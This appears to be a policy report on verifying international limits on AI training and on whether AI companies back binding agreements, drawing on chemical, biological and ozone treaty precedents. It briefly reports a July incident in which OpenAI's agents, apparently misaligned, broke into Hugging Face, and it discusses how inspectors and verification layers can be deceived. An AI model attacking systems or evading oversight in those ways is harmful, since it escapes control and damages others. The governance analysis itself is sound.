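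Inspectors can check that a declared training run is the real one by repeating parts of it. The developer hands over its code, its data and the checkpoints it saved during training. The inspectors pick some stretches between checkpoints at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match the next checkpoint. If a developer has faked 5 percent of 10,000 stretches and inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent.

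Those 60 stretches are only 0.6 percent of the run. But for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, rerunning them would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 87 days on 1,000 trusted chips. Such trusted clusters don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved problems, such as how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

Reruns can confirm that the declared work took place, but they can't rule out extra work on the same chips. Inspectors would need to estimate how much computing the site could have done, for instance from electricity use, and compare that with what it declared. The estimate would have to be extremely accurate. A site with 100,000 chips can do 5 × 10^26 operations in 145 days, so a 1 percent error could hide 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the draft's limit. I think this is a strong reason to combine these estimates with network taps or slow cables.

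These methods are also better at detecting new training than at checking what finished models do. Scher and colleagues accepted this limitation in 2025 because models then didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks outdated if recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei thinks. Verifiers might also struggle to distinguish a model doing research from one serving customers.

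### Inspectors, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective and well established, but it is expensive and invasive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used non-working copies of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to pass an inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify who is showing them around and test whether the machines work.

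Challenge inspections would be too slow for the largest sites. In the table, 100,000 chips reach the draft's limit in 7 hours, while a government has 24 hours to admit inspectors. Large sites would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment there all the time. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

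Whistleblowers can reveal things that machines can't detect, such as a manager's plan to mislead inspectors. The draft would offer them asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. Governments could set up such a programme now, but nobody knows how well it would work. If each of 200 people on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 percent. The chance for the larger project would also fall to about 18 percent if fear of the state cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore least likely to expose small projects in repressive countries, though the risk of leaks might deter a country from starting a large one.

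Embedded evaluators would be closer to resident inspectors. In Amodei's plan, which Anthropic has committed to, each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models are safe. They examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. His June proposal for a federal law asked for at least one independent evaluator but not an embedded team.

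When METR and Redwood visited OpenAI, the company chose the period they could examine. Continuing access would remove that weakness. An embedded evaluator might have asked questions in June, when OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign and let the test run continue. Evaluators could also check things that can't be detected from power use, such as whether a company released a model after it had failed a safety test.

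Evaluators can report only on companies that let them in, so they would not detect a secret project elsewhere. For a treaty, it also matters whom they report to. China would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company, and vice versa. The MIRI draft therefore has the United States and China supply embedded auditors for selected high-risk organisations. Accepting these auditors would be a much larger concession than letting in an evaluator such as METR.

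Baker and colleagues hope that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification: features on the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But a hidden data centre would have no taps or sensors, and its owner could refuse the software updates that would make the chips traceable. If only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence still worked, the chance of a miss would rise to 12.5 percent.

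Even that would deter cheating in the two-company game if the penalty were only slightly larger than certain detection would require. But the even odds are invented, and the layers may be less independent than Baker and colleagues hope. For example, a state that intimidates whistleblowers can also intimidate the people inspectors interview. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have built and attacked many more prototypes. The think tank IFP has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

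### What companies would have to reveal

Companies have good reasons to fear inspection. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and a developer's code and data show how to build the next one. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector would approve an American developer's training code, and vice versa. Anthropic, which wants to keep its models from Chinese-owned companies, would presumably find this hard to accept.

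The draft's protections are mostly procedural. Inspectors look at data under supervision, the system logs what they see, and they can't take storage devices out of the building. Sensitive sites can have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But inspectors can still remember what they read, and a clever training method may be short enough to memorize.

Technical designs try to give inspectors an answer without giving them the secret. One is to record only a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file and is practically impossible to turn back into it. A company can hand over fingerprints of its checkpoints every day without revealing the models. If a dispute arises, it takes the actual files to a computer that both sides have examined and physically secured. The computer repeats the work, compares the fingerprints and reports only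 whether they match. The methods differ a good deal in how much they expose:

| Method | What outsiders learn | What protects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | It reveals nothing about the work |
| Power meter | When the chips are busy, and the rhythm of their work | A meter can sit outside the computers |
| Network tap | Potentially all the data that passes | The tap can store fingerprints only |
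| Rerun | Code, data and weights, inside the trusted computer | Only the verdict leaves |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of what an employee sees | Contracts and the evaluator's reputation |

The least intrusive methods generally reveal the least about whether a company is complying. Reruns are an exception if the trusted computer works as planned, but it would then be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the computer's chips.

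Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could be abused. A system that lets governments switch off chips would give whoever controls it power over every company and country that uses those chips, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would exempt small-scale computing.

Verification could make money for some companies. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how exported chips were being used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Nvidia might then have a commercial reason to support monitoring, if its customers would accept chips that allow it. Frontier developers would instead gain the knowledge that their rivals were bound by the same limits.

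### Why open-weight models and terrorists escape

Most of these methods are meant to detect thousands of chips working together for weeks. A terrorist who wants an AI's help with a weapon doesn't need that much computing power, because he can download a finished model and run it on far less hardware than it took to train. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using model weights that are already public.

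The draft bans large-scale further training of existing models, but adapting a model can take far less computing than the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts, and weakening its safeguards may too. Whistleblowers don't help much against a group of five people who share a cause. Police methods have a better chance. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations against illegal chip sellers and close monitoring of the black market, which could stop a small group from assembling a large cluster. But these methods would not stop the group from using a model it had already downloaded.

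Verification could do more against terrorists before a developer publishes a model's weights than afterwards. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone get weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tests were genuine and that the developer had released the same model it tested. The second check is easier for open-weight models, since anyone can compare the public file's fingerprint with that of the tested model.

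The tests would be harder to get right. Users can remove a model's safeguards, so testers would have to measure what it can do without them, which might mean a developer could never publish its best models. The rule would also have to be global, as Amodei said of his own proposed tests, because a terrorist needs only one capable model.

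## When other industries backed binding international controls

Chemical companies once feared foreign inspectors for much the same reasons that AI developers do now, but they eventually asked the US Senate to let the inspectors in. A few years later, drug companies faced a similar request and refused an important part of it. DuPont defended one of its best-known products for more than a decade, then called for an international agreement to limit it. OpenAI has compared the body it wants to the international nuclear inspectorate, but these cases are better evidence of how companies respond to controls, because the secrets and sales at stake belonged to private firms.

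### The chemical industry and the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1993, bans chemical weapons and requires civilian plants to accept international inspections. American chemical companies didn't make these weapons, but others could make them from the ingredients the companies produced for medicines and pesticides. The companies faced a risk of misuse, as do AI developers who worry about terrorists.

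The companies' main fear was losing trade secrets. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led much of the industry's work on the treaty, said that a good one would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent of the treaty, read this out at a hearing in April 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, replied that negotiators had since fixed the problem. The companies had obtained several protections:

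- Plants below certain sizes had nothing to declare. For most ordinary organic chemicals, the threshold was 200 tons a year.
- Each plant due for routine inspection could help to settle in advance what inspectors would see.
- If another country accused a plant of cheating, the American government would negotiate which rooms and records the inspectors could enter. Negotiators called this managed access.
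- Inspectors who leaked secrets would be personally liable.

The industry worked for these terms for about 20 years. It declared its support for a global ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra, according to IDSA (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* recounts that the industry's American association tested the draft rules in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. The association also tested the reporting forms and then lobbied the Senate. That is the fourth level of support on the scale in the first section, and the trial inspections come close to the fifth.

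The burden was small. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file reports, more than 90 percent of them on a three-page form. Only about 200 sites would also face routine inspections, 40 a year, or about one visit per site every five years.

Staying out of the treaty would also have hurt American companies, because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that didn't join. At the hearing, Webber estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year in imports and exports was at risk, correcting his earlier claim of $600 million in exports alone. That was less than 0.2 percent of the industry's annual sales of over $365 billion. He called it the tip of the iceberg, but even several times as much would have been a small part of the business. Joining had another advantage, because the treaty would hold foreign competitors to standards similar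 to the strict export controls American companies already followed.

Smaller companies were less happy. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical worried that visitors could copy a process just by seeing how his plant ran it. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee that big companies cope with regulation so much better than small ones that regulation keeps competitors out. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection at a rocket-propellant plant, in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified details of the product. Webber's members had evidently decided to accept this risk, and the trial inspections gave them some basis for the decision.

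The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds majority it needed, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). Industry support made it much harder to argue that the treaty would ruin American business, though it may not have decided the vote.

### The drug industry and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol to add them. In a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, the trade association PhRMA set out which parts American drug companies would accept. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000) reports that the industry supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating but opposed visits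 to plants that had not been accused of violations.

PhRMA had backed the chemical treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* notes. But that treaty exempted plants that made ordinary chemicals by biological processes, so it probably required little of biotechnology firms, whereas the protocol would have applied to their core work. In a sidebar to the paper by Klotz and colleagues, Penny Cass quotes a 1999 act of Congress that said one strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. PhRMA's 1998 position paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, also mentioned harm to companies' reputations and the cost of new regulation. A badly handled visit by Russian officials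 to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had made the industry warier.

PhRMA wanted each site's manager, not the government, to decide what inspectors could see. It also wanted companies to approve any declaration about their plants and to comment on proposed inspectors. Both groups expected the protocol to require a vote before an investigation could start. But under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. In a council of 40, stopping an inspection takes 30 votes. If starting an investigation needed a three-quarters majority instead, 11 members could block it.

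On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes could make it acceptable. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives business secrets as one reason among several. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said that the country had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see an almost random sample of them, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Visits could also expose American research on defences against germ weapons, the largest such programme that any participant had described. Some governments also wanted the protocol to abolish export controls.

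The government's doubts predated PhRMA's position paper. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), the United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought international inspectors couldn't verify compliance. Mahley also said that officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those wouldn't work. If so, Washington would have refused even if the drug companies had accepted everything. But that is the government's own account. A critic writing for the Arms Control Association that summer blamed the administration's hostility to arms treaties in general.

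Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because they needed consensus. Russia, which other countries suspected of running a secret weapons programme, wanted definitions that could have protected such a programme, and Iran and others insisted on weakening export controls. Yet some fifty countries had spoken in favour of finishing the negotiations, according to the Acronym Institute. Some diplomats suspected that a few of these countries were posturing because they knew the United States would refuse.

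The companies' influence was probably indirect. They pressed for limits on what visits could reveal, and the government then objected that visits would reveal nothing useful. They also gave senators no reason to fight for the protocol. Some years later, in a report for CSIS, experts from drug and biotechnology companies proposed a way of monitoring the convention that was designed to protect business secrets, which suggests that the confidentiality problem was solvable.

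### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In the meantime it opposed restrictions, and a spokesman pointed to the more than 200,000 American jobs connected with CFCs.

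American regulators nevertheless phased out most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s, after large customers had begun to abandon them. European governments rejected the American approach. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and had too many factories, so prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade. In 1980 DuPont helped organise a lobby against further limits. When the political pressure eased, the company stopped funding research into substitutes.

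In September 1986 DuPont changed sides, endorsing a worldwide limit on CFC emissions and saying that substitutes could be available in about five years if the incentives were right. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This looks like the highest level of support because no treaty yet required it, but a DuPont vice-president had been telling colleagues that other producers would publicly withdraw from the business if DuPont didn't act.

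DuPont said it based its decision on the science. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That explanation is plausible for 1988 but weak for 1986, when the company's own statement said that measurements showed no persistent change in ozone over 20 years. DuPont had long cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. In 1986, when an answer seemed decades away, it cited the same uncertainty as a reason for limits.

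Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to DuPont's financial motive. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. If substitutes replaced only 40 percent of the old volume at five times the price, revenue would double. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Dialogue Earth reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the protocol, and that in 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of a "billion-pound market". Some observers think expiring CFC patents also mattered, but DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe.

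DuPont already knew of possible substitutes in 1980 and shelved them, so money alone can't explain the timing. By 1986, scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the threat of regulation at home had returned. American environmental officials were calling for an immediate 85 percent cut. DuPont's environmental manager for Freon thought strict national rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The treaty was milder than such rules and also bound European competitors. American negotiators had to assure DuPont that those competitors would gain no advantage from it.

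Historians disagree about how hard DuPont pushed for a treaty. Smith (1998) writes that between 1986 and 1988 the company lobbied for a quick agreement and a stronger one. Maxwell and Briscoe say that it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and publicly supported limiting production rather than cutting it immediately. Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". That is consistent with supporting a treaty, because DuPont was objecting to rules that bound only American producers.

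The bargain turned out less well than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed DuPont's windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying any of them.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The three cases suggest five conditions that make companies more willing to accept binding rules. Three cases can't prove that these are the right conditions, and two of the cases involve DuPont, since one of its executives also signed the chemical association board's letter endorsing the weapons treaty.

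| Condition | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules bind rivals too | Yes, and outsiders lose trade | On paper, but most visits would go to law-abiding countries | Yes | Only if China joins and others can check |
| Secrets stay safe | Mostly | Companies thought not | Yes, with no forced licensing of substitutes | Not yet |
| The cost is small | Yes | Disputed | Yes, for DuPont | No |
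| Companies have something else to sell | They could keep their products | They could keep their products | Yes, at higher prices | Existing models, for a while |
| National rules would be worse | Staying out would cost trade | No | Yes | Barely |

AI differs most from these industries in what controls would cost the companies. The chemical weapons treaty left companies' products on the market, and DuPont gave up CFCs, which barely made a profit and whose prices had been flat for years. An agreement to pace AI would limit access to the newest models, which is the main thing OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Anthropic's annualized revenue was rising by $10 billion a month in October. Investors valued the company at about 18 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if they expect much more growth. Google and Meta have other large businesses, so they could afford a limit more easily.

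The companies would lose much less if they all slowed down together, because customers would have no better model to switch to. They would also save money on training. But an agreement could still hurt the leaders. If it capped capability, companies a few months behind would soon reach the cap, and some would give their models away. Frontier models would then become a commodity, much as CFCs did before 1986. For DuPont, the treaty replaced a commodity with specialised products that few rivals could make. A cap on AI could do the reverse, though a slower pace would do less damage.

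AI developers' secrecy problem resembles the drug companies' more than the chemical companies'. An inspector at a chemical plant looks mainly for a short list of forbidden substances, and the plant can hide almost everything else. A model's weights are more like a valuable strain of bacteria, since whoever gets a copy has the product. Methods for inspecting AI without exposing weights are still immature, and AI companies haven't yet tested a complete set of treaty inspections, as the chemical industry did in seven trials.

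Mahley argued that inspections work for chemical weapons because the ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. In this respect, training a frontier AI model is more like the chemical case, and running a downloaded model is more like the biological one. Companies could therefore help design a workable agreement on training and still have good reason to doubt that one on use would work.

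Whether rivals join a binding agreement depends partly on what they would lose by staying out. The chemical treaty cut non-members off from some trade, and an AI agreement could do the same with advanced chips. But the United States already withholds many of these chips from China, so the threat would be weaker. Offering to sell China more chips if it accepted inspections might work better, though Anthropic would probably object.

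Domestic rules are currently too mild to push AI companies towards a treaty. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are mainly about transparency, and none imposes anything like the 85 percent cut that DuPont had reason to fear. This could change if Congress limited how fast American companies may train new models. Like DuPont, they would then have reason to want the same limit on their foreign competitors, so even companies that had lobbied against the law might support a treaty.

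## What AI companies have said about international agreements

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI asked for an international authority over AI. The United States had no law on frontier models at the time, whereas DuPont had asked for a treaty when it expected strict rules at home.

### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. Companies could begin by voluntarily doing what the agency might one day require, and individual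 countries could follow with laws.

Under the proposal, developers below the threshold would be free to build models without licences or audits. The agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. Altman and his co-founders also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much capability grew each year, an early version of the speed limit Amodei proposed in 2026.

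The agency OpenAI proposed would be stronger than the IAEA, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't shut down a plant. It would still do little about terrorists once models below the threshold became good enough to help them. OpenAI didn't give a number for the threshold or a date, and it made no commitments of its own.

### The Seoul commitments

A year later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

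Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep it below the threshold, whatever their rivals did. But each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has crossed it, which weakens an otherwise strong promise.

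No official body checks whether companies keep the pledge, so outsiders have done so. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. xAI had only a draft policy ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledge by not publishing details of its safety tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and neither company was penalized.

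In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' safety plans but asked governments to enforce transparency about them and to help measure the risks, including through outside evaluators. It also wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using the technology for military dominance. Amodei's proposals a year and a half later still included both demands.

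In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments through a Chinese industry association. The commitments resemble the Seoul text, but they give American companies no way to check on Chinese companies.

### The July and August letters

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would keep developing it if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, treats his September essay, which came after the July letter, as a change of course.

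In that letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools for coordinating yet exist. More than 1,100 people had signed by July 28, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, later put the number at about 1,337. He lists senior signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which he calls the major Western laboratories. Those from Google DeepMind included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

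The personal comments that The Decoder collected show that the signatories had settled little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer, the Google employee who fears that pacing could do more harm than good, signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, which would raise the antitrust problem again.

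The companies' endorsements also differed. OpenAI wrote on X that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools, and it wanted to start building them.

Some employees went further than their employers. In June the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, called on the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

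The August letter dealt with bad actors more directly. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more common within months and that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*. They asked governments to share intelligence, provide funding and coordinate their defences internationally. They asked frontier developers, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, for better testing, model access for defenders, training and "significant funding", but the letter doesn't specify an amount.

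The cyber letter does not require limits on anyone's models, which is probably why so many organisations could sign it. Almost everyone in this debate wants stronger defences, but they disagree about whether to restrict what attackers can get, and the signatories took no position on that.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the July attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

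He also says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can now study how this happens and how to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on alignment.

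His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. They ask very different things of Anthropic.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised in September |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Each company, with governments requiring it of the rest | To do it now, whatever its rivals do |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democracies | Companies together, with legal help from governments | Nothing on its own |
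| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Nothing, since only states can do it |

Anthropic therefore committed only to the step that doesn't require it to slow down, although evaluators could delay a release if they found a problem. Amodei asks others to agree before anyone limits the rate of progress. This makes sense in the two-company game, where a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff. His essay still goes further than the July letter because it includes one promise that doesn't depend on anyone else.

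Amodei's third step has four levels of agreement with China, in order of difficulty. ABC News describes the first three, and The Indian Express reports his doubts about the fourth.

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or allowing users to make them.
2. Tests of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks, possibly under a global standards body.
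3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A full pause, which he thinks is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

The ban would be demanding if it covered what users do. Zhipu and Moonshot publish models whose safeguards users can remove. China could hardly promise that nobody would make a biological weapon with them unless it tested such models before release and held some back. The United States would have the same problem with Meta's open models. A ban that covered only governments' own weapons programmes would be much easier to sign but would do nothing about terrorists.

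Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, policy writer Aditya Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites could count missiles. He prefers the example of the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. By that standard, governments should start with what they can already check. In November Amodei proposed a fixed waiting period before a new model may help build the next one, which is at least easier to define than a rate.

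### The terms for China

Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He would keep the export controls, close the loopholes Anthropic listed in May, and protect models better against theft. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

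Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to hold China back to get a mutual deal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to compute.

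Amodei's essay doesn't settle whether the speed limit would apply to everybody or only to models at the frontier, and that choice determines who loses from it. Suppose American models are six months ahead and the limit halves development speed. If it applied to everybody, China would need twelve months to reach the current American level, so its lag would double. If it applied only at the frontier, China could continue at full speed until it caught up, which would take twelve months. Beijing would object to the first version and Washington to the second.

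Sinha uses a two-player race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. Sinha reports that the countries can escape this outcome if the one behind fears a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't help. He criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

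Chips seem to matter too, based on a simple calculation. Suppose the country behind values winning at 100, and sprinting gives it a 30 percent chance of overtaking a paused leader and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It will sprint unless it would lose more than 200 in a catastrophe. If export controls cut its chance of overtaking to 10 percent, a loss of 67 is enough to stop it. But if the controls also convinced it that winning was worth 300, the threshold would return to 200. Talk of "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump put it that month, could have the same effect.

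### What the other chief executives agreed to

Altman accepted the most. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. He didn't name a rate of progress that OpenAI would accept, or take up Amodei's terms for China. In October he called the White House accord, a voluntary domestic agreement, "much better than nothing" and said more would be necessary, according to *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026).

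Musk wrote only that Dario Amodei was right. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but of the three, only Altman matched Anthropic's promise. Hassabis's clearest condition is still the one he gave in January, that every competitor must pause too.

Zuckerberg was not among the endorsers. In August he had argued for wide access and for coordination between laboratories if they saw signs of harmful behaviour, and in September he said that customers already give companies a reason to fix their models. Sinha writes, without giving a source, that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company each telephoned Trump in August to oppose a proposed self-regulator for the industry, because it would entrench the three leading laboratories. If this is right, Musk helped to stop one form of industry coordination a month before he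 praised another, though he could consistently want pacing and distrust a regulator that his competitors would dominate.

### At the Security Council

Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN Security Council on September 23. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Altman warned of AI making decisions that people could no longer understand or control. He told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and wanted publicly accountable governments to help shape them. A government could agree with this statement about who should decide without changing anything.

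Amodei asked states to do four things: agree that nobody may make biological weapons with AI, test models against shared standards, get better at evaluating models and checking compliance, and set up an international system for reporting serious incidents. These roughly match the two easiest levels in his essay. Hürriyet's list doesn't include the speed limit or export controls. Export controls would have been awkward to request with China's ambassador present.

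Reporting incidents may be the least burdensome of the four for companies, since it doesn't limit what they build. It would also have been useful in July, when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. A victim in another country might have waited longer. But a reporting system works only if the company notices the incident, and OpenAI's staff had dismissed a warning in June.

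The United States opposed a global regulator at the same meeting, so neither man risked having a binding rule imposed on his company soon.

### Whether the calls serve the companies

A common suspicion is that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale, which Alberto mentions without endorsing. Anthropic had already confidentially filed its draft prospectus when the essay came out, and it sold its shares ten weeks later. Warning that its own industry could soon lose the internet to rogue agents is an unusual way to attract investors, but it does suggest to them that the product is extremely powerful.

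UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei asked for a federal law with limits on the pace of AI development. He would have had less reason to do so if the share sale had been his only motive. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is a gain of roughly $130 billion at the valuation used in the share sale. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. But if investors reward a company for promising restraint, the promise costs it less than it seems to.

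A more serious charge is that rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and operate it for their own benefit. If a model of a given ability needs a certificate, companies that already have one keep their place and newcomers have to pay to enter. A speed limit on all developers would also lengthen the lead that Anthropic and OpenAI have over smaller developers, while a limit on the frontier alone would shorten it.

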